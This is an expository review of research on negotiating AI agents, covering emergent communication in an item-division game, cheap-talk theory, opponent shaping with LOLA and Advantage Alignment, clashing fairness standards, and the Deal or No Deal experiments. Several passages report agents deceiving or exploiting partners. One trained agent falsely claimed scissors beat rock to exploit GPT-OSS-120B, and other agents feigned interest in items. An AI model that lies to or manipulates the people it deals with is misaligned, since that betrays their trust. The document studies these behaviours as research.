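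Selfish agents with only messages, or with no channel at all, did little better than if one player had taken everything, because both demanded all the items on every turn and one or the other got them. When selfish agents could see proposals, they could refuse greedy ones. They then divided the items so that both got about the same reward, and the score rose to 0.87.

Prosocial agents scored 0.95 without any channel, since one could divide the items by its own values and the other could accept blindly. They may have gained a little more through timing, if players with strong preferences tended to propose and the others to accept. Adding messages raised their score to 0.99, but opening the proposal channel as well lowered it to 0.92. Cao and colleagues suspect that proposals, which have a meaning from the start, led the learners into a habit that kept them from developing the messages.

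Cao and colleagues did not report agreement rates, but a minimum can be inferred from the scores. A game without a deal scores zero and no game scores more than 1, so the agreement rate cannot be lower than the average score. Prosocial pairs with messages must have agreed in at least about 99% of games, but for selfish pairs with messages the minimum is only 75%.

### Whether the messages carried information

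In one recorded game between prosocial agents, the pool contained four items of one type, five of another and one of a third, here called books, hats and a ball. Agent A valued a book at 1, a hat at 7 and the ball at 9. Agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. With only the message channel open, A first proposed to keep the hats and the ball. B replied with a message, and A then proposed to keep only the hats. B valued the ball one point more than A did, so the change raised their combined score from 72 to 73, the maximum.

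Player A sent the same symbol six times on both of its turns. This was typical of the player who moved first, who conveyed no information to the other. The player who moved second used a wide range of symbols. Only one player needs to share its values, because the other then knows both sets and can work out the best division alone.

Cao and colleagues trained a separate network, called a probe, to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. For prosocial pairs, the probe predicted 81% of B's values correctly but only 26% of A's, compared with 20% for guessing without messages. For selfish pairs, it predicted 25% and 21%. The probe predicted 94% of the selfish agents' accepted proposals, but it did equally well without the messages because these agents always asked for everything.

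A probe can show that messages contain information, but not that any agent uses it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is better evidence that Cao's prosocial agents used their messages.

Others have had trouble reproducing that rise. In *emergent-comms-negotiation*, a public reimplementation by ASAPP Research (2017), prosocial agents scored about 0.83 with messages only and at least 0.90 with neither channel. The messages-only score varied a lot. Results also depended on the settings. Selfish agents with both channels scored about 0.25 when given a large bonus for randomness in the decision to accept, and at least 0.80 when that bonus was cut and the bonus for randomness in proposals was cut by less. Noukhovitch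 and colleagues (2021) also failed to replicate the message-channel result in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. Shared rewards give agents a reason to talk, but these learners do not reliably learn how.

### Why selfish listeners ignore costless messages

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Suppose A believed everything B said and left B the items that B claimed to value. A selfish B would then claim to value everything highly. A would learn that the claims are uninformative and ignore them, and B would have no reason to make them informative. This outcome is called a babbling equilibrium.

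If the players share a reward, exaggeration harms B as well, because it brings B items that A values more. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is babbling, as in every cheap-talk game (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, lecture slides). Even fully cooperative learners therefore have to escape the babbling equilibrium.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between two parties whose interests only partly align. A sender knows a number θ and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In the standard example, θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, the sender wants it to equal θ + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own target. The bias b measures how far their interests diverge.

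Complete honesty cannot last, because a sender whom the receiver believed would report θ + b. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains θ, and the receiver chooses the middle of that interval. A sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two resulting actions. If θₙ is the nth boundary, this condition gives

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

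so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The sender can use three distinct messages only if the bias b is below 1/12, and two only if b is below 1/4. With b = 0.1, it can reveal only whether θ is above or below 0.3. When b is 1/4 or more, it can reveal nothing. A larger vocabulary does not help. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, the conflict of interest limits how precise messages can be, whatever the capacity of the channel.

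Cao and colleagues saw their selfish agents' silence as consistent with this theory, but the theory predicts silence only when interests diverge enough, and nobody had shown that they do in the item game. Several types of item may also make honesty easier. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods of random quality and wants to sell one, no matter which. The seller would exaggerate the quality of both but has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A player dividing items can likewise say which ones it wants most, but this is less credible than the seller's claim because players can feign interest in an item, as the agents of Lewis and colleagues did.

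The messages-only condition was a particularly hard test for selfish agents because the responder could not see proposals, and so could not refuse greedy ones. A selfish proposer should therefore demand everything, whatever messages it receives. The condition with both channels open is a fairer test, and in it messages did not improve on the 0.87 that the agents achieved with proposals alone.

### How much conflict communication can survive

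Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how much two agents' interests conflict. In their game, a sender has a target on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle b further round. The sender sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each loses the distance between that point and its own target. The agents share a target when b is 0°, while at 180° their targets are opposite each other, so one loses exactly what the other gains.

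Selfish agents trained with standard reinforcement learning did communicate in this game, but they communicated less as the angle between their targets, b, grew, and negligibly from 120° onwards. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. A receiver that knows nothing misses each target by 90° on average. If the sender reveals everything, the receiver goes to its own target and misses the sender's by b, so revealing everything helps the sender only when b is below 90°. At larger angles, both could still gain if the receiver chose a point between the targets, but a fully informed receiver would go to its own target instead.

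Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which messages influence the receiver to the sender's benefit and the receiver's detriment. Measuring whether messages influence the receiver does not distinguish the two. Communication emerges only if both players benefit, so the original item game was a poor test for it. In that game, the player who moved first learned to hide its proposal. When they changed the rule for ending a negotiation so that both players stood to gain, selfish agents learned to communicate there too. The earlier negative result therefore applies to one set of rules and does not establish a general limit on selfish learners.

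*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) suggests that learners can communicate even more than equilibrium theory allows. In it, a Q-learner plays the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. With no bias, the learner always ended up delivering at least 98% of the possible benefit, even when it started by babbling. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, it never settled. When θ was low, the sender kept adopting messages used for slightly higher values, and the receiver kept correcting for the exaggeration. Messages that fell out of use lost their old meaning, and the sender began using them for middling values. Both players still did better than in the best equilibrium, which, with a bias of 0.2, would reveal only whether θ is in roughly the bottom tenth of its range.

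The result depends on the receiver knowing the sender's current policy at every step. Calvano and colleagues expect messages to be less informative if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender. In the item game both sides learn at the same time, which may help explain why communication is much harder to obtain there.

Language models don't have to invent a language, and talk helps them even when conflict is severe. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two models bought materials for their own private projects from a shared stock. Each could send up to five messages before they bought simultaneously, and both got nothing if together they tried to buy more than the stock held. Yao and colleagues measured compatibility as the best joint reward divided by the sum of what each model could earn if it had the stock to itself. Dividing a fixed sum scores 0.5,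 and Cao's item game averages about 0.68.

| Compatibility | Share of available value without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The benefit of talk was about as large at 0.5 as at 0.8, probably because messages in this game can prevent collisions. A model that announces what it will buy and then buys something else risks getting nothing. In Cao's game, players can already avoid collisions by seeing each other's proposals, so messages could add only information about values, which selfish players have more reason to misrepresent.

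### Prosocial reward as an adjustable weight

Experimenters can also reduce the conflict by changing what agents want. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, write player 1's reward as

R₁ = X + λY,

where X is its own score, Y is the other player's score and λ is between −1 and 1; player 2's reward mirrors it. Selfish agents have λ = 0. Prosocial agents with a fully shared reward have λ = 1, and λ = −1 makes the game zero-sum.

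Intermediate weights remove only some disputes. If the players value an item at u and v, both want it only when u/v is between λ and 1/λ. In the earlier pool, player 1 values the book at 1, a hat at 3 and a ball at 1, and player 2 values them at 4, 0 and 2. Selfish players both want the book and the balls. Once λ exceeds 0.25, player 1 would rather player 2 had the book, and once it exceeds 0.5, the balls too. Above 0.5 the two agree on the whole division, although each still cares more about itself. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues trained agents at such intermediate weights, so it is unknown whether useful messages appear gradually or suddenly as λ rises.

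### What a prosocial agent loses to a selfish partner

Cao and colleagues trained a single agent against a community of ten, of which either one or five were prosocial, and then tested it on the prosocial members. With proposals visible and partners anonymous, a selfish agent trained in a community with one prosocial member obtained 81% of the pool's total value to it when it moved first and 76% when it moved second. When name tags identified its partners, it learned which ones it could exploit and obtained 96% and 95%. With name tags and five prosocial members, it obtained essentially all of the value.

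A prosocial agent is easy to exploit because it counts its partner's points as its own. It has no reason to hold out for a larger share unless this would increase the total, and if it refuses a deal, it loses its partner's points as well as its own. In an efficient deal between two prosocial agents, each gets about 68% of what the whole pool is worth to it. If a selfish partner takes every item it values, the prosocial agent gets only the items that are worthless to that partner.

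This loss has little effect on the usual score. Even when the selfish partner takes everything, the pair gets about 73% of the available value, compared with 99% for two prosocial agents using messages. The prosocial agent's own reward falls by the same amount, since that reward is the pair's total. The weakness does not appear in self-play, because the partner is also trying to maximize the total and never takes advantage. To detect it, an experimenter needs to pair the agent with selfish partners and report each player's payoff separately.

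Self-play also hides agents' reliance on conventions that other agents don't share. In the one community where prosocial agents developed a language, different pairs of agents used the symbols differently, even though all the pairs had one agent in common. When symbol pairs were ranked by how often each pair of agents used them, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.22 to 0.27.

Liao and colleagues measured how much performance can fall with a new partner. They had a language model play 500 games against itself, retrained it on the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated this ten times. They then tested the model with people who played for the same objective:

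| Training reward | Agreement in self-play | Agreement with people | Pareto-efficient in self-play | Pareto-efficient with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96.4% | 76.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Shared | 91.0% | 64.0% | 89.6% | 38.0% |

Agents trained on the shared reward score almost twice as high on efficiency as selfish agents in self-play, but lower when paired with people. Those people also received the shared reward, so exploitation cannot explain the drop, although human mistakes explain some of the failed agreements. Self-play can also make agents look worse than they are. At the highest level of conflict in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini obtained 79.8% of the available value when paired with each other, but 63.7% and 68.2%, respectively, when paired with copies of themselves.

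One response to exploitation is to let the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff depend on the partner. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents that give part of their reward to others according to the relationship they infer, which lets them cooperate while limiting what a selfish partner can take. Another response, which Cao and colleagues suggested, is to have the same agents meet repeatedly, so that a player can punish a partner whose messages proved false. Researchers have since used a repeated version of the item game to study opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its actions change what its partner learns.

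## Repeated bargaining: retaliation, opponent shaping and rival ideas of fairness

When the same two agents bargain many times, each can protect itself from a selfish partner by answering a greedy round with one of its own. Learning agents rarely discover this on their own. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) turned Cao's item game into a repeated game to study this problem, and changed the learning rule so that agents learn to retaliate.

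### A repeated game without rejections

In each round, one agent values a given item at 5 and the other values it at 1, and chance decides which. Both agents see both values. They then claim part of the item at the same time, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 5 (all of it). An agent with value v that claims p, while its partner claims q, receives

p × v / max(5, p + q).

If the claims add up to 5 or less, both agents get what they claimed. Otherwise they share the item in proportion to their claims. Negotiations therefore cannot fail, and every round has a payoff. Duque and colleagues made the values public because their method uses the partner's payoffs in training. With private values, this would have given it an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

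Suppose agent 1 values an item at 5 and agent 2 values it at 1. If both claim all of it, each gets half, worth 2.5 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2. If agent 2 claims nothing, agent 1 gets the full 5. Each agent has the higher value about half the time, so if both always claim everything, each earns an average of 1.5 per item. If each claims only the items it values more than the other does, each earns an average of 2.5.

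### Why ordinary learners become greedy

Within a single round, an agent always earns more by claiming more. When agent 2 in the example raises its claim from 0 to 5, it gains 0.5 points and its partner loses 2.5. Only the partner's later behavior can make this unprofitable. If the partner retaliates by claiming all of an item that agent 2 values at 5, agent 2 loses 2.5 points.

Policy-gradient methods treat the partner's policy as fixed and make an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning it earned more than the agent's average in that situation. Early in training, the partner has not yet learned to respond to earlier claims, so the only reliable effect of a greedy claim is the extra 0.5. Both agents learn to claim everything, and neither then has a reason to do anything else. Duque and colleagues observed this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient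 method.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Opponent shaping drops the assumption that the partner's policy is fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the payoff it will get after its partner's next learning step:

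V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which a change in θ₂ raises the partner's payoff fastest, and η is the size of the step. If the step is small, the expression is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating it with respect to θ₁ gives the ordinary update plus a new term,

η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain or lose if its partner's policy changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which its partner learns. LOLA omits the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on agent 1's parameters.

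Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if neither does. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA agents −1.06. Most LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

LOLA has two main drawbacks. The new term contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also attributes LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead because they expect the other to respond.

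### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues reached a simpler rule by building on *LOQA* (2024), which shapes the partner's estimates of what its actions are worth. Let A₁ₜ and A₂ₜ be the two agents' advantages in round t. The derivation has four steps:

1. If the partner's policy π₂ depends on agent 1's parameters, the gradient of agent 1's payoff has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient. The other multiplies A₁ₜ by the effect of θ₁ on the logarithm of the probability that the partner takes action bₜ.
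2. Assume that the partner chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ₂), where Q₂ is the total payoff it can expect after that action. Ignoring the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the effect in step 1 is then β times the effect of θ₁ on Q₂.
3. Agent 1 influences Q₂ through its own later actions. The policy-gradient formula expresses this influence as a sum over those actions, each weighted by the partner's advantage at that time.
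4. Collect all the terms that concern agent 1's action in round t. The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which a modified advantage replaces A₁ₜ.

The modified advantage is

A*ₜ = A₁ₜ + βγSₜA₂ₜ, where Sₜ = Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁ₖ.

Sₜ adds up how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, weighting recent ones more, and γ is the weight on future rounds. If the partner's earlier behavior was good for agent 1, Sₜ is positive, and agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the partner. This makes the partner's earlier behavior more rewarding for the partner, so it learns to repeat that behavior. If Sₜ is negative, agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that hurt the partner.

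Take an item that agent 1 values at 1 and its partner at 5. If both have been claiming all of it, giving it up costs agent 1 0.5 points and gains its partner 2.5. Treating these amounts as the advantages, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, gives:

| Earlier rounds (Sₜ) | Ordinary advantage of giving up the item | Added term | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+1) | −0.5 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Neutral (0) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
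| Bad (−1) | −0.5 | −2.25 | −2.75 |

An ordinary learner becomes less generous in all three cases. With the modified advantage, an agent becomes more generous after good rounds and much less generous after bad ones.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA contains a similar product of advantages if the partner's policy has a particular mathematical form. They also proved that the new term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, because every action used there has an advantage of zero. Because mutual greed is also an equilibrium, the method has to steer agents away from it before they fully settle there. With more than two players, the formula uses the sum of the other players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this version to investment policy.

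### What the agents achieved

The table shows average payoffs per item, divided by 5. On this scale, mutual greed scores 0.30 and full cooperation 0.50. Where two scores appear, the second is the partner's. The cooperative partner always leaves the other agent the items that agent values more, and the greedy partner always claims everything.

| Agent | With its own kind | With a cooperative partner | With a greedy partner |
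|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| PPO with shared reward | 0.36 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.34 |

The scores support a more modest claim than Duque and colleagues' conclusion that Advantage Alignment solves the dilemma. Two Advantage Alignment agents achieve only a quarter of the possible gain over mutual greed. A greedy partner scores almost as well against them (0.34) as they do with each other (0.35), so it has little incentive to change. Retaliation does reduce the greedy partner's score, which is 0.41 against agents trained on a shared reward.

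Mistrust may not be the main reason for the low scores. Even agents with a shared reward, which have no reason to be greedy, scored only 0.36 with each other. In a sample game, the Advantage Alignment agents began greedily and conceded gradually, which lowers the average over 16 rounds. Training was also unstable. Duque and colleagues tested the agents from the point in training when they had earned the most, which may inflate the results.

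### Retaliation among language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only one number in the usual update. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models on three games of ten rounds each.

One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabeled A and B so that the models could not simply recall the game. Another, Split No-Comm, closely follows the game above, with hats, books and balls that are worth 1 or 10 to each agent. In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other, but neither knows at first who has the winning hand. Each sends the other a message, and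 then both claim coins simultaneously. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so an agent can discover that its partner lied and punish the lie.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. Honest communication is therefore not enough for an efficient division, because knowing who should get the coins doesn't give either agent a reason to leave them to the other.

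Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. The table shows average payoffs per round. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy partners follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative partner is a model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, and the greedy partner is a model trained only on its own.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
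|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

These agents obtain about 60% of the possible gain over mutual greed in both games, compared with a quarter for the earlier networks. A greedy partner now does much worse with them than a cooperative one would. But Advantage Alignment agents also exploit partners who never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they earn more from an unconditional cooperator than from a copy of themselves, because they still maximize only their own payoff.

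The method failed in two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play but are included in the averages. If those two runs scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

The strongest evidence that retaliation made cooperation worthwhile comes from training new agents, purely for their own payoff, against fixed opponents. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. An agent trained in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

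Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the new term, agents became greedy in every run. In Split No-Comm, the score fell to 82.7 when agents did not practice against older versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, the score fell to 27.0 without a better estimate of the agents' advantages, which Piche and colleagues obtained by playing the same deals several times and comparing the results. If β is too large, agents can increase the new term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

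The method did not transfer easily to Olmo3 7B, where three attempts using the settings chosen for Qwen all ended in malformed output. Piche and colleagues also paired agents only within the same training run, so their scores do not show whether agents from separate runs would cooperate.

### When fairness has more than one meaning

In the games above, it is clear what cooperation means. The agent who values an item more should get it, and over time chance favors both agents equally. In other bargaining games, two agents may both want to be fair and still disagree about which deal is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. Their simplest example has the following payoffs, with player 1's first:

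| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to make the same choice, but player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. The utilitarian standard, which maximizes the sum of the payoffs, favors B (5 against 4). The egalitarian standard, which maximizes the smaller payoff, favors S (2 against 1). The Nash product is 4 for either choice, but it rises to 4.5 if the players toss a coin that both can see, because their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5.

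These standards diverge because the payoffs are unequal. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for B, and 2 and 3 for S, every impartial standard would recommend the coin toss. The degree of inequality also matters, so an experimenter can make the standards disagree by changing one payoff. Let x be player 1's payoff when both choose B, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. When x is 2.5, all three standards favor S. They diverge once x exceeds 3. When x is 8, the utilitarian standard favors B, the egalitarian one still favors S, and the Nash product is highest if the players choose B in five rounds out of six.

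Some demands remain unreasonable under any impartial standard. If the two possible outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 prefers (1, 11), but it has a lower sum, minimum and product.

### How agents come to punish each other's fairness

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Each agent has one policy that pursues a chosen standard together with its partner and another that minimizes the partner's payoff. It switches to the second policy when it detects that the partner has gained by departing from the standard.

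They tested these agents in a game on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. A "disagreement coin" benefits only the player of its color. The total is highest if the players always collect the cooperation coin. A standard that also penalizes inequality lets the player who benefits less take a disagreement coin now and then. A conflict can develop as follows:

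1. The player who benefits more from cooperation coins follows the utilitarian standard and expects both players to collect only those.
2. The other player follows the standard that penalizes inequality, and takes a disagreement coin to catch up.
3. The utilitarian compares this move with the one its own standard prescribes. It sees that its partner gained by departing from the standard and treats the move as cheating.
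4. It punishes its partner by waiting, so that they cannot collect the next cooperation coin.
5. The partner's standard does not allow this refusal either, so the partner also starts to punish. If both keep waiting, both score zero.

Each player punished the other for following a different impartial standard, though neither was trying to exploit the other. Stastny and colleagues also proved that, in a broad class of repeated games, two players whose policies are optimal for conflicting standards can end up punishing each other permanently.

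A simpler failure occurs in the game with choices B and S, where a utilitarian player 1 keeps choosing B and an egalitarian player 2 keeps choosing S. The tit-for-tat agents do not treat the mismatch as cheating, since neither player gains from it, but they have no way to resolve it and keep scoring zero.

### Self-play hides the disagreement

Agents trained together do not have this problem, because they learn the same standard, so their success in self-play can be misleading. Opponent shaping can teach agents to cooperate without teaching them all to cooperate in the same way. Nobody gives LOLA agents a standard, but in the B and S game some training runs settled on B and others on S. Each pair was efficient in self-play, but agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs did cooperate with each other, because that game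 has only one obvious way to cooperate.

In the coin game with unequal benefits, Stastny and colleagues score each pair of separately trained tit-for-tat agents by how close it came to the best outcome under any of the standards. A score of 1 means the pair reached the best outcome under at least one standard, and 0 means complete failure.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts utilitarian | Player 2 accepts inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
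|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents share a standard, they score 0.82 or 0.95. When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is averse to inequality, they score only 0.12, but if they swap standards, they score 0.92. This is probably because each player then holds the standard that favors the other, so neither demands more than its partner will accept. Different standards are harmful mainly when each player holds the one that favors itself, which is also the combination self-interested developers would be most likely to choose.

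### Accepting several standards

The last row and column of the table show the remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose. The agent starts with one standard from a list it accepts. If its partner appears to follow a different standard on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behavior that fits no standard on the list. When one player accepts both standards, the worst score rises from 0.12 to 0.69.

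Searching takes few rounds if the list of standards is short. Suppose that both players in the B and S game accept both standards and notice a mismatch after one round. Each round, they have an even chance of matching, so they waste one round on average. If they had ten standards that each required a different action, they would waste nine on average.

### How a less flexible partner exploits the remedy

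A player who accepts both standards will eventually adopt whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. The table below shows how much that player loses in the B and S game, where each player either insists on the outcome it prefers or accepts both. If both are flexible, they reach each outcome half the time. The payoffs are averages per round and leave out the few rounds spent searching.

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 accepts both |
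|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If player 2 is flexible, player 1 gets 4 by insisting and 3 by also being flexible. If player 2 insists, player 1 does better to give in and get 2. Player 2 faces the same kind of choice, so each player wants to be the one who insists, and the original dispute over B and S becomes a dispute over who should be flexible. In another equilibrium, each player insists with probability 1/3, so one pair in nine never agrees.

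Stastny and colleagues argue that accepting additional standards makes neither player worse off. This holds if the partner insists on a single standard, but if player 2 is already flexible, player 1 loses a point per round by becoming flexible too. Such a loss cannot be seen in the scores from their coin game, because an outcome counts as ideal if it is best under any of the standards, even if one player was pushed into the standard it likes least.

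A player can partly defend itself by choosing its preferred standard more often. If player 1 picks B 90% of the time and player 2 picks each option half the time, they still waste only one round on average, and player 1's average payoff after they match rises from 3 to 3.8. But player 2 can do the same, and if both pick their own favorite 90% of the time, their chance of matching in a given round falls to 18% and they waste between four and five rounds on average.

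A better search method cannot remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose player 1 uses a policy from an equilibrium that leads to B, and player 2 uses one from an equilibrium that leads to S. Player 1 can then get at most 2 points per round, because that is what the best response to player 2's policy earns. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 1. Together they get at most 3 points per round, although B would give them 5 and S would give them 4. To do better, at least one of them needs a policy that concedes more to a partner with a different standard, but such a policy gives that partner a reason to insist on its own standard.

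All of this assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. When payoffs are private, as in the original item game, a player could also misreport its own so that an agreed standard of fairness selects the deal it wants.

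## Deal or No Deal: agents trained in simulation negotiate with people

A player with private payoffs can misrepresent them, so its partner has to infer the true payoffs from its offers. An agent trained only with other programs may be poorly prepared to do this with people. Researchers have tested this on Deal or No Deal, the item-division game that Lewis and colleagues introduced.

### How the rules create conflict

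Two players with private values divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Three constraints on those values shape the conflict between them:

- All the items together are worth 10 points to each player. Neither side has more at stake, and a player who values one type highly must value the others less.
- Every item has value for at least one player, so no item is irrelevant to the outcome.
- At least one type has value for both players. Without this rule, each player could sometimes take everything it wanted, and both would score 10.

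The amount of conflict still varies widely. If the players have identical values, every deal adds up to 10 points, so they are dividing a fixed sum. At the other extreme, the players want different items. For example, the pool might hold one book, three hats and one ball. Player 1 values the book at 9 and the ball at 1, and player 2 values the book at 1 and each hat at 3. Their interests barely conflict, because if player 1 takes the book and the ball and player 2 takes the hats, the payoffs are 10 and 9.

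The constraints also let a player infer something about its partner's values. For a pool of one book, two hats and three balls, there are 14 sets of whole-number values that add up to 10. A player who values all three types can't rule out any of these sets for its partner. A player who doesn't value the hats can rule out five, the four in which the partner doesn't value the hats either and the one in which the partner values only the hats. An agent that has played thousands of games can learn such patterns.

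Lewis and colleagues paid people to play the game in English and collected 5,808 dialogues. After talking, the two players separately entered the deal they thought they had made, and both scored zero if the entries conflicted. Later researchers have drawn their games from a published database of 6,796 pools with values for both players. Researchers still use the game to train language models, as in *IB-RL* (2026) and work by Liao and colleagues.

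### The first agents got better deals but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the human dialogues. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they tried two ways to make it bargain harder. The first was reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitator. In the second, which they called rollouts, the agent generated ten candidates before each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

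The table shows average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The simulated partner is the imitator.

| Agent | Agent's score with simulated partner | Agent's score with people | People's score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

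Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the simulated partner by 1.7 points but lowered its score with people by 0.4. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their reinforcement-learned agents outperform imitators in negotiations with people, but without rollouts this is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal, where the reinforcement learner averaged 6.4 points and the imitator 6.2. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts averaged 8.0 points per deal but failed to reach one in more than two out of five negotiations. Pairs of people agreed 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points each.

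The agents had learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner tended to give in, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. The pay may have made it easier for them to refuse. When they collected the dialogues, Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents for each one, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. If the people who tested the agents were paid on the same terms, they lost no money by turning down a poor deal.

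Reinforcement learning also affected the agents' English. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the agents' language diverged from human language when both learned at once. They also made one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Even so, the model became slightly worse at predicting what people wrote. Its perplexity, a measure of this error, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Part of the change may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English. A clearer fault was that agents sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people. In the human dialogues, people usually wrote such phrases at the end, so the agents had probably learned that partners rarely argue after them.

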